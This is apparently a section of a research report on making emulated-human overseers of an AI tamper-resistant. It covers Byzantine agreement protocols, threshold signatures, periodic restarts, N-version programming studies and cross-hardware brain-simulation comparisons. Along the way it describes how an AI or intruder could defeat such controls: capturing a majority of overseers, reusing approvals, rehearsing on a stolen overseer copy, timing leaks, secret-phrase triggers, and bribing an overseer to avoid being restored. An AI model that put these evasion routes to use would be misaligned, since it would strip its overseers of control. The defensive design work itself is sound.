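If no action can go ahead without the overseers' approval, their indecision is only a nuisance. Indecision is more dangerous if the operators also need that approval to switch the AI off, because the AI keeps running in the meantime. A safer rule would suspend the AI when the overseers give no answer.

Excluding slow overseers from the group would be even worse. Suppose an intruder controls two of five overseers and delays the messages of two others. If the group excludes the two slow ones, the intruder controls a majority of the remaining three.

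### A protocol that tolerates delay

Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published a protocol in 1999 that never relies on deadlines to keep honest members in agreement. Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), give a fuller version. For a group of 3f + 1 overseers it would work as follows:

1. One replica, the primary, assigns the case file a number and sends the number and the file's fingerprint to the others.
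2. Each replica that accepts the assignment tells all the others. Once 2f + 1 replicas, including the primary, have backed the same file, no other file can get the same support for that number under that primary.
3. Each replica that has seen this support announces the fact. When 2f + 1 replicas have announced it, the file is settled, and the choice survives even if another replica takes over as primary.

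If up to f of a group's n replicas may be captured and silent, a replica cannot count on hearing from more than n − f. But the silent ones may be honest and merely slow, so up to f of those it did hear from may be captured. Any two sets of n − f replicas share at least n − 2f members, and up to f of those may be captured, so at least n − 3f are honest. At least one honest replica has to be in both sets to prevent them from backing different files, so n must be greater than 3f. In a group of four with one captured replica, any two sets of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest.

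The protocol uses timers only to replace a primary that seems to have failed. A timer that goes off too early causes a delay but cannot make two honest replicas settle on different files. The waiting time doubles after each failed attempt, and the role of primary rotates, so captured replicas can hold it at most f times in a row. An attacker who delays messages can stall the group, but the group will resume once the delays end. Castro and Liskov tested the protocol on a file system with four and seven replicas, which ran between 2 per cent faster and 24 per cent slower than ordinary unreplicated versions. Overseers would spend far longer reading a case than exchanging these messages.

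Castro and Liskov assume that replicas given the same requests in the same order will produce the same results, which the standard approach to replication requires (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016, *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication*). Exact copies of one emulation on identical machines could do this, but emulations of different people could not. Overseers emulated from different people can still use the protocol to settle matters on which honest members should agree exactly, such as the file and its number, but each has to reach its own verdict.

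In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) make the proposal closest to redundant overseers, but they are less careful about this difference. They suggest running 3f + 1 AI modules, preferably built differently by different vendors, and acting on what enough of them agree on. In one example, four modules in a self-driving car classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while a fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. They also suggest restarting or replacing a module that disagrees too often. But an overseer who refuses alone may be the only one who noticed the danger, and automatic restarts would let a captured majority remove honest dissenters.

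### How many overseers, and at what cost

The number of overseers needed depends on the voting rule and on who can be trusted to distribute the file and count the votes. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services* (Schneider, 1990) gives 2f + 1 as the minimum for a majority vote when f overseers have been captured, because the honest ones then still outnumber them. The table uses a cost of $40,000 an hour for one emulation, the central estimate in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. The table's last column assumes that one overseer has been captured and approves everything, while each honest one independently approves 1 per cent of harmful actions. In the bottom row, an action needs 2f + 1 approvals.

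| Arrangement | Overseers needed | Hourly cost to withstand one captured overseer | Hourly cost to withstand two | Chance that a harmful action gets through with one captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous approval, with a trusted voter and a common file | f + 1 | $80,000 for 2 | $120,000 for 3 | 0.01 |
| Majority approval, with a trusted voter and a common file | 2f + 1 | $120,000 for 3 | $200,000 for 5 | 0.02 |
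| Overseers reach agreement among themselves | 3f + 1 | $160,000 for 4 | $280,000 for 7 | 0.0003 |

Requiring unanimous approval is the cheapest way to stop harmful actions, but a single tampered replica can then block everything the AI proposes. If all their work stops, operators may be tempted to switch the overseers off.

The group of four does best because a harmful action needs three approvals, so two honest overseers have to make the same mistake. In Castro and Liskov's system, f + 1 matching answers are enough, because at least one comes from an honest replica and honest replicas all give the right answer. Honest overseers can be wrong, so if two approvals out of four were enough, a captured overseer would need only one honest overseer to make a mistake, and harmful actions would get through about 3 per cent of the time. However, under the three-approval rule, a captured overseer that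 refuses everything would force the other three to be unanimous, which would lead to more wrongful refusals.

Running four overseers all year would cost about $1.4 billion, and running seven would cost about $2.5 billion. Across the memo's range of chip numbers, four would cost between $80,000 and $320,000 an hour, and seven would cost between $140,000 and $560,000.

Operators could save some of this cost by running the agreement protocol on ordinary computers, since settling which file to judge does not take a human mind. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) describes a system in which 3f + 1 inexpensive machines agree on the order of requests and 2f + 1 expensive ones carry them out. With this design, four small servers and three emulations could withstand one captured machine in each group for little more than $120,000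 an hour. A fourth emulation would then be optional. It would add $40,000 an hour but allow the three-out-of-four rule, which would cut harmful approvals by a factor of about 67 if honest overseers make mistakes independently.

Extra replicas also make theft easier. Yin and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants secret data only has to break into the weakest machine, and any added machine might be the weakest. In this case the overseer itself has to be kept secret, because an AI with a stolen copy could practise on it. Yin and colleagues put a row of filtering machines between the replicas and the outside world, and these machines pass on only the answers that enough replicas have given. This would make it harder to send out a copy of the overseer, although they acknowledge that an intruder might still leak information in other ways, such as through the timing of replies.

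### Doing without a voter

The component that counts the overseers' votes is still a single point of failure. In Castro and Liskov's system, the requester counts the replies, which avoids the problem because a corrupt requester would mislead only itself. With overseers, the AI is the requester, so this arrangement would let it declare its own request approved.

The machine that would carry out an action, such as a payment system or a laboratory robot, must itself check that enough overseers have approved the action. In the simplest method, each overseer has its own signing key, and the machine counts the valid signatures. A threshold signature scheme combines these into a single signature that any k of the n overseers can produce together but fewer than k cannot. The machine acts only if it receives that signature.

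The usual way to divide a key among several holders uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point. Suppose the key is 7, and the person setting up the system hides it in the line y = 7 + 3x. Overseer 1 receives the value at x = 1, which is 10, and overseers 2, 3 and 4 receive 13, 16 and 19. Any two of them can work out where the line crosses the vertical axis and recover the 7, but one alone learns nothing about it. If recovering the key should take three overseers, the person hides it in a parabola instead, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and do the arithmetic with remainders.

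The overseers can sign without revealing their shares. In the example, the key equals twice the first share minus the second, or 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. In some signature schemes, each overseer can sign with its own share, and anyone can combine the results by the same formula. The overseers can therefore sign "without ever reconstructing the keys", in the words of ICMC's conference listing *Threshold Cryptography* (2026).

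The threshold k has to be larger than f, or the captured overseers could sign by themselves. It also can't exceed n − f, or the captured overseers could block every action by staying silent. With four overseers, one of which may be captured, k can be two or three, and three is safer for the reason given above. Each signature should cover the exact action, the fingerprint of the file and the case number. Without the case number, an AI could reuse an old approval. Lamport and colleagues recommend sequence numbers for the same reason.

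Some single points of failure remain. Whoever creates the key may keep a copy, unless the overseers generate it jointly. The machine that checks the signature could have a flaw, although it has a much simpler job than an overseer and is easier to inspect. An AI that can operate the robot by some other route doesn't need a signature. An intruder who steals k shares can sign without changing any overseer's mind, so each share needs its own protection, even from the computer that runs the emulation.

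The technology is not yet settled. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, issued the final version of its call for threshold schemes in January and scheduled preview talks on candidates as late as October. Public analysis of the submitted schemes is to follow.

### Rejuvenation

A group that can withstand one captured overseer will not stay safe for long if an intruder can take one this month and another next year. Castro and Liskov therefore restart every replica at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects it. The group can then survive any number of break-ins over its lifetime, as long as no more than f replicas fall within what they call the window of vulnerability. Its length is

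T_v = 2T_k + T_r

Here T_k is the time between changes of the keys that replicas use to authenticate their messages, and T_r is the longest time a replica stays captured before a restart repairs it. The keys must change because an intruder who copied them could keep impersonating a replica after its restart. Castro and Liskov suggest T_k could be as short as 15 seconds. For their file system, the whole window could be a few minutes.

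It would be longer for emulations. At the memo's 3 to 5 petabytes, one emulation's state would take 50 to 83 minutes to load at a terabyte a second. If a restart takes an hour and the operators restart four overseers in turn, each one restarts every four hours, and an intruder could control it for up to three hours. One overseer is always out of action on this schedule, so under the three-out-of-four rule a single captured overseer could block everything. Avoiding this would require a fifth emulation, which would cost another $40,000 an hour.

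Restarts work best against an intruder who needs a long time for every break-in. If each break-in takes more than three hours, the intruder loses the first overseer before gaining the second. Restarts do little against an intruder who can reuse the same flaw minutes later, or who prepares several attacks and launches them together.

The intruder must also be unable to tamper with the restart mechanism. Castro and Liskov rely on a timer that software cannot change, a small recovery program in read-only memory, and a separate security chip that holds each replica's private key. They expect these protections to work only while the attacker has no physical access to the machine.

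A restarted replica in Castro and Liskov's system keeps its data, compares them with the other replicas' data and replaces whatever is corrupt. Emulations of different people cannot repair one another's memories this way because their memories differ. An overseer restored from an old copy forgets every case since it was made, while a recent copy may already contain the tampering.

Restoring an emulation also erases everything that person has experienced since the last save. If emulations are conscious, this may be a serious wrong even if the original person consented before the scan, because the copy may want to keep those memories. An overseer who dreads the next restore would have a reason to listen if the AI offered to prevent it.

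### What the theorems assume

Every guarantee in this section assumes that at most f replicas are compromised, and the theorems give no estimate of how likely that is. If more than f are compromised, traditional protocols make "no guarantees whatsoever" (Li and Mazières, *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems*), and the captured replicas can make the system accept any result.

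The chance that a harmful action gets through is therefore at most

P(more than f captured) + P(harmful approval, given at most f captured)

If honest mistakes are independent, a group of four overseers that requires three approvals can bring the second term down to about 0.0003. Voting rules and agreement protocols do not reduce the first term, so it sets a floor on the total, like the one in the beta-factor model. If the AI has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw that lets it into all four machines, the total is about 5 per cent.

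Castro and Liskov acknowledge the same limit in their system. To make shared failures less likely, they suggest having different people administer the replicas, in different places and with different configurations, and running separately written versions of the software. The library they describe did not support separately written versions, but they had recently developed an extension that did.

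## Experiments with independently written programs

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, every version runs on the same input, and a voter takes the majority output. Operators could use this method to produce the software that a group of overseers runs on. Experiments with N-version programming are also relevant to the overseers themselves, because they show how often people working separately on the same hard problem make the same mistake.

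The idea of checking work by having it done twice is much older than N-version programming. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, suggest that Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend using two computers, meaning two people doing sums. Supporters of N-version programming also hoped to save money. If versions failed independently, each could be fairly unreliable, and someone even suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists. Avizienis acknowledged that the method rested on the conjecture that programmers working separately would rarely make errors that appeared at the same moment.

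### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson tested that conjecture in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a Pascal program for an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

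Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another and gave each student 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the test would not filter the same faults out of all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on one million further cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million cases would correspond to about twenty years of use.

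Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 cases with multiple failures, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post. The excess is 100.51 standard deviations (the z statistic), far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

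One of the shared mistakes concerned testing whether three points lie in a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The angle is zero if that point is at an end of the row and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attribute the mistake to a poor understanding of geometry. They do not blame the specification, which asked whether the points lay on a line and left the method to the programmer. Researchers had also used and corrected the specification in an earlier experiment.

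Programs with the same mistake did not always fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when rounding matters. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed together on only eight cases. Other joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Searching two programs for identical bugs is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will fail together.

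About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these shared faults affected programs from both universities. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other people. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when some cases are hard for everybody.

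### The dispute over the method

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that Knight and Leveson had not done N-version programming properly. Knight and Leveson had imposed no particular development method, the acceptance test was short, and the specification was only six pages long. Avizienis and Lyu pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which produced six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

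In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that it is wrong to count identical faults, since a voter compares outputs, and that they found no sign that anyone at UCLA had tested for independence. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the students did their own testing in addition to the acceptance test, and their programs failed on only 0.07 per cent of cases. Programs in an earlier UCLA experiment failed on 27 per cent, although the test cases there may have been unusually difficult.

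Their best evidence came from a NASA project in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using methods similar to UCLA's. The group that analysed the results, which included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Joseph also argued that a voter gives a wrong answer only if the failing programs are wrong in the same way. If they all give different answers, there is no majority and the system returns nothing. Knight and Leveson replied that returning nothing is also a failure. Overseers could treat the lack of a majority as a refusal, but this would rarely help, because overseers that wrongly approve a harmful action cast the same vote even if their reasons are unrelated.

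The objection about scale is stronger. The 1986 programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, far shorter than a brain simulator would be, and Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other problems.

### Later experiments with human programmers

In 2002, teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote 34 programs, one per team, for the same task as the NASA project, which was to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might have failed. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, ran the programs on 100,000 random cases. Thirty programs never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times in total, but two of them failed on the same case only 57 times, and three never did. If the failures were independent, multiplying the programs' failure rates would give about 63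 joint failures, so overall the programs did not fail together more often than expected by chance.

Pairs of programs differed in how often they failed together. If failures were independent, one pair would have failed together about eight times and another about 17, but the first did so 25 times and the second never did. All 57 joint failures involved one badly written program, whose programmers had typed in intermediate results for particular test cases instead of computing them. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement over the NASA project to a corrected specification, better teaching and a tidier procedure. That may be right, but four failing programs are little evidence.

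They also estimate that majority voting among three programs cut failures by a factor of about 15,000. This is too high because they divided the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three, although each failing pair belongs to 32 of those groups. Counting all 32 gives a factor of about 456, still far better than the 19 in the 1986 data.

The largest study, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008), used more than 2.5 million entries to an online programming contest, covering over 1,500 problems. In a pair of programs, an error goes undetected only if both programs make it. Pairs of reliable programs had about a hundredth as many undetected failures as single programs. That is a large gain, but if each program failed once in 100,000 cases and the failures were independent, pairing would reduce undetected failures by a factor of 100,000. Only unreliable programs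 failed almost independently. Writing the two programs in different languages (C, C++ or Pascal) added little further benefit.

The pattern fits Littlewood's worry that the faults remaining after improvement are mostly shared ones. If the same is true of people, overseers chosen for their excellent judgment would make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes would be shared.

### The 2026 repetition with AI programmers

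In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test, and 27 of those made no mistakes in a million further cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29.20).

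Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases per million on average and a group of three on 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. If the programs failed independently, a group of three would fail with a probability of about 3p², where p is the failure probability of a single program. With p at 387 per million, that is at most 0.45 per million, and somewhat less after allowing for differences in quality between the programs. Voting therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of about three, compared with at least 860 under independence.

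Nearly all the failures that remained after voting occurred on the same 419 inputs. The published counts would be explained if 18 of the 48 programs failed on all of them. A random group of three would then include at least two of those 18 programs 31 per cent of the time, so such groups would fail on about 131 of the 419 inputs on average. On the same assumption, groups of five would still fail on about 111 cases per million.

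Most of these failures came from a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the AI systems calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Changing the coding tool, which usually meant changing the vendor too, did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 per cent of same-tool pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 per cent of different-tool pairs. For programming languages, the figures were 63 per cent for the same language and 55 per cent for different ones. Using only Codex would have helped more than mixing tools, since none of its 11 accepted programs ever failed, but the acceptance test could not have shown this in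 advance.

Ron and colleagues blame weaknesses in the specification for most of the shared errors, but their own examination of the code only partly supports this. They found one ambiguity, about how to compare angles that are very close to a limit, but the circle conditions seem clear, and most of the programs got them right. The cause matters for overseers because operators can rewrite unclear instructions but have no such fix for hard cases.

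A broader study supports mixing models, though the benefit was limited. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages. Majority voting in groups of three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that would be possible if the programs failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44 per cent. When every program in a group came from the same model, the figures fell to 27 and 24 per cent. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and varying the prompt hardly helped.

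The twelve models were well behind the best of 2026, so their error rates are out of date. The comparison of how much different sets of programs gained from voting may stay valid for longer. Programs from one model gained least, and they are the closest equivalent in these experiments to copies of one emulated person.

The table compares the three experiments for which the effect of majority voting can be calculated in the same way. The figures are average failures per million test cases, and the 1986 voting figures come from Littlewood and colleagues.

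| Experiment | Programs | One program | Majority of three | Majority of three if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 698 | 37 | At most 1.5 |
| Cai and colleagues | 34 | 1,391 | 3 | At most 5.8 |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 | At most 0.45 |

### Three ordinary programs or one good one

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that diversity is worth paying for even when failures are linked. He thought three programs of ordinary quality would do better by voting than one excellent program that cost as much as all three. The argument depends on voting becoming more effective as the individual programs improve.

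Littlewood and colleagues checked this against the 1986 and NASA data. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst of the 1986 programs one at a time. The factor of 19 fell to 7 after four removals and rose to 92 after fifteen, an erratic trend but broadly in Hatton's favour. The NASA data show the opposite trend. Voting helped most, by a factor of 64, where a single program failed about 6,400 times per million, and only about halved failures where a single program failed 38 times per million. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to settle the question, and conclude that it is very difficult to tell in advance which trend a project will follow.

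Ron and colleagues show that the average group of three programs beats the average single program, and they say this confirms Hatton's claim. But Hatton compared the group with a single program that received the whole budget, which they did not test. Nogueira and colleagues found that no combination of models beat the best single model. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes a 2001 article in which Lui Sha compared spending a fixed budget on one program with splitting it among several, and almost always preferred the single program.

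Voting more clearly helps protect against a bad program. In the 2026 experiment, the worst single program failed 10,469 times per million, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. This protection is not guaranteed for every group. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

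Operators with $120,000 an hour to spend on overseers would face a similar choice between running three emulations and running one with three times as long to study each case. The single overseer might well be the better buy if honest mistakes were the only danger, but an intruder would need to alter only that one emulation.

### From accidental faults to tampering

Many security holes are ordinary programming mistakes, such as a missing check on the size of an input, so the experiments give good reason to expect that separately written operating systems or brain simulators would have some of the same holes. Nogueira and colleagues also found that programs were more likely to fail together on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allows, and attackers often try such inputs.

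The measured failure rates are much less useful against an opponent who can choose the inputs. The 419 troublesome inputs in the 2026 experiment made up 0.04 per cent of the random tests. An opponent who knew them could submit only those, and a randomly chosen group of three would then fail 31 per cent of the time instead of 131 times in a million.

In these experiments, voting fails only when two programs go wrong on the same input, but an intruder may not need a shared flaw. A person or an AI breaking into computers can use one flaw on one machine and an unrelated flaw on the next, provided the first machine hasn't restarted in the meantime. An AI could still attack each machine's network connection in a different way, even though the agreement procedures described earlier stop it from sending each overseer a different case file.

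As a rough calculation, suppose that every program that failed at least once contained a flaw an intruder could use to take it over. In the 1986 experiment, 21 of the 27 programs failed at least once, so an intruder could capture a majority in 89 per cent of all possible groups of three. In the 2026 experiment, 21 of 48 did, which gives 40 per cent. The assumption overstates the danger from the known faults, because misjudging a triangle doesn't usually give an intruder control of the computer. But it also ignores possible flaws in the chip and operating system, which could let an intruder take over even a program that never failed.

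Different software should still make an attack harder, because finding two flaws normally takes more work than finding one, and a clumsy attempt on one machine might produce a disagreement that operators notice. None of these experiments measured how much extra work an attacker would need, because nobody in them was looking for flaws to exploit.

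## Simulation studies: whether one brain model behaves the same on different machines

Operators hope to detect tampering with one of two copies of an overseer by noticing when the copies disagree. This works only if unaltered copies agree. Nobody can test that on a human emulation, but neuroscientists have often run the same small brain model on two kinds of computer and compared the results. The two runs usually look alike on average, but the individual pulses that neurons send one another, called spikes, rarely match for long.

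### Why unaltered copies diverge

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round as they calculate, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 to 0.3 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.6. A simulated neuron may add up thousands of inputs, and on a machine with many chips those inputs can arrive in a different order on every run.

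Machines may also store numbers differently. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST* (van Albada, Rowley and colleagues, 2018) compared NEST, a program for ordinary computers, with SpiNNaker, a computer designed for simulating neurons. NEST stored a synaptic strength of 0.0878 correctly to about 16 digits. SpiNNaker stored it as 0.0869 or 0.0859, depending on where the synapse was.

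Random numbers are another source of difference. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes a simulator whose developers changed how it builds networks. Given the same seed (the number that starts the random sequence), the new version produces a different network from the old one. An emulation would take its wiring from a scan, but it might still need random numbers to imitate unreliable synapses.

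Tiny differences can grow because a neuron either fires or doesn't. If rounding pushes its voltage just over the threshold, it sends a spike to thousands of other neurons, some of which may then fire when they otherwise wouldn't have. *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* gives this chaotic growth as one reason researchers can often compare simulators only statistically. Living brains are sensitive too. London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one extra spike in a rat's cortex causes about 28 more in the neurons that receive it.

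Single neurons recover from small differences more easily than networks do. *Spark* (2026) compares standard neuron models in two simulators and reports that the two versions quickly match again after one produces an extra spike. Van Albada's team explains that a neuron has a short memory, so two copies receiving the same input converge. In a network, though, neurons supply much of one another's input, so once some spikes differ, the inputs differ too.

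### Identical for hours, then completely different

In *Reproducing Polychronization*, Pauli, Weidel and colleagues (2018) tried to reproduce a published model of 1,000 neurons in the simulator NEST. The model learns by strengthening or weakening its connections according to the timing of spikes. The team copied the wiring, initial voltages and random inputs from the original so that both programs had the same start. The original run produced 4,305 groups of neurons that fire in a repeatable sequence, while ten runs of the first NEST version produced five.

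The team traced most of the discrepancy to four differences in how the programs handled synapses. After the team fixed these, the two programs could produce identical spikes for several hours of simulated time before diverging completely. The remaining cause was rounding. One program calculated 0.04v² + 5v and the other calculated (0.04v + 5)v, which are algebraically equal but can give slightly different results on a computer. Once the team put every operation in the same order, all the spikes matched for the full five hours.

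This model exaggerates the problem because its numerical method was unstable and often produced absurd voltages of around 1,000 millivolts. The exact copy reproduced that flaw. Both programs were also written in C++ and ran on the same machine, so the experiment doesn't show that exact agreement would be as easy to get on different chips.

Pauli and colleagues then wrote a freer version, with standard methods for the synapses and its own random numbers. Its firing rates and connection strengths looked much like the original's. But the network could settle into either of two rhythms, at about 60 or 40 cycles per second. The exact copy settled into the faster rhythm in 87 of 100 runs, the freer version in only 14. If emulated people had alternative states like these, two careful versions of one person could tend towards different states, and a few test runs might not reveal the difference.

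The time step mattered too. In the table, the second and third versions both calculate voltages accurately, but the third also times spikes in steps of 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1. The firing rates are from runs that settled into the slower rhythm.

| Version | Spikes per neuron per second | Repeating groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 3.28 | 4,300 |
| Accurate voltages, 1 ms spike times | 2.73 | 13,000 |
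| Accurate voltages, 0.1 ms spike times | 2.84 | 151 |

Anyone who checked only the firing rates would have thought the last two versions nearly equivalent.

### When the averages match

Van Albada's team used a much larger model, which represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million fixed-strength synapses. The team simulated ten seconds on each machine and compared how often neurons fired, how irregular their firing was, and how closely it was correlated between pairs. The NEST and SpiNNaker results differed about as much as two NEST runs with different random seeds. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) uses the same three measures to check 15 minutes of the model's activity on a newer kind of chip.

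This is good evidence that either machine can simulate a typical network of this kind. But van Albada and colleagues gave each run its own random wiring, so they did not test whether two machines reproduce the same particular network, which matters here because an overseer has to be a particular person.

Average activity can also stay the same when the network changes. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on the same cortical model and reports that the model's correlation measures do not change when every synaptic strength is set to the average for its type. The substitution loses little in this model, where the strengths are random and mostly close to average. In a real brain, synaptic strengths store much of what a person has learned. Replacing them with averages could destroy memories and skills, and a check of average activity might miss the damage.

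In *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (2018) took five snapshots of a 1,000-neuron model, switched off learning, and ran each snapshot for 60 seconds both in a C program and on SpiNNaker, with the same wiring, synaptic strengths and inputs. The individual spikes did not match. Firing rates differed by 0.41 standard deviations on average and the other measures differed by less, but statistical tests detected a difference on five of the six measures. The neurons that tended to fire together on one machine were mostly not the ones that did so on the other. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between these patterns was 0.18 to 0.21, compared with about 0.1 when the team shuffled the neurons' labels.

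Their comparison still helped find faults. In an early SpiNNaker version, eight neurons sometimes fired 1,000 times a second because a number was too large for its storage space. A comparison would probably also reveal tampering with effects this obvious. A later revision brought firing rates and correlations closer to the reference but made the spikes too regular, which the team noticed only because it measured regularity separately. An intruder who knew which measures the operators used could tamper with the model without changing them.

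Some hardware cannot run the original model. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) moved Shiu's fly brain model to 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which process spikes directly. The model's connection strengths ranged from −2,405 to 1,897. The team capped them at −256 and 255 to save memory, which left most of them unchanged. To check the result, the team compared each neuron's average firing rate with its rate in the original model. The test stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons and activated only a few hundred others, so most of the simulated brain was silent.

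A model can produce the same spikes on two machines while its internal state differs. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), a worm model on the same type of chip matched a standard simulator well on spike timing but not on voltages between spikes. The voltage correlation was 0.43 in the larger versions of the model and −0.14 in the smallest. Only one type of neuron fired, so comparing spikes was a weak test.

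### Exact comparison or comparison by verdict

Designers could make copies comparable by specifying every detail of the emulator's arithmetic, including number formats, rounding, the order of events and the method of generating random numbers. Separate teams could then build the emulator for different chips, and untampered copies with the same inputs would hold identical data at every step. Storing all values with the same number of binary places would help, because the order of addition then doesn't affect the sum unless it overflows. Each machine could regularly publish a short fingerprint of its state, which would change if an intruder altered even one synapse, even if the overseer's verdicts stayed the same.

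This makes tampering much easier to detect, but every copy has to follow the same specification, including the same neuron model. An argument or image that manipulates one copy would manipulate them all identically, so the fingerprints would still match. The copies would also need the same inputs at the same simulated instant, so they couldn't read different briefings. Chips that imitate neurons with analogue circuits could not be used. Upkeep might also be difficult, since Senk and colleagues found it hard to run versions of NEST only a few years old on recent hardware.

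Alternatively, each team could build its emulator in its own way. A flaw in one would then be less likely to affect the rest, but the spikes would diverge and operators could compare only the verdicts, which contain very little information. Suppose tampering changes an overseer's verdict on one case in a thousand. Operators would need about 3,000 random test cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one changed verdict. At an hour per case and $40,000 an hour, testing one overseer would cost about $120 million. If the intruder had changed the overseer's verdicts only on proposals containing a secret phrase, random cases would almost certainly never reveal it.

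Operators could combine the two methods by giving each emulator design its own exact specification. They would save an overseer's state every hour, record its inputs, and later replay some of those hours on a second machine of the same design. Any difference in the final state would mean a fault or tampering. Replaying a tenth of the hours would add about a tenth to the running cost. It would soon expose a lasting change to the software but have only a one-in-ten chance of catching a single edit to the overseer's memory, because replays of later hours would start from the edited state and match. It would also miss manipulation through the recorded inputs, because the replay would reproduce its effects.

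### A common state for different programs

*BASE* (Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov, 2001) extends Castro and Liskov's protocol to separately written programs and lets them compare their stored data as well as their final answers. Two file servers may arrange the same folder differently on disk and give its files different internal numbers. The designers of a BASE system therefore write a common description of the data that matter to users, such as file names and contents. Each server has a small program, called a wrapper, that translates between its own data and the common description. The replicas can then compare fingerprints of the common description and ignore everything else. Rodrigues's *Combining Abstraction with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance* explains that a damaged replica can also recover its data from replicas that run different software.

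The obvious way to compare copies of one person is by their lists of synapses and synaptic strengths. But these lists would drift apart even in untampered copies, because an overseer has to learn, and what it learns depends on its spikes. If the synapses never changed, the lists would stay the same even when the spikes differed. Capping the strengths on a machine, as Wang's team did, would also prevent it from reporting the original values.

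A higher-level description, such as what the person believes and intends, might be more stable. There is some evidence that brains store information without depending on exact spikes. The model network in *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* keeps a stable representation of a stimulus even though its spikes vary greatly. However, *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural responses in mice feeling objects with their whiskers were precise to the millisecond, often with as little variation as is theoretically possible. Exact timing may therefore matter only in some parts of the brain.

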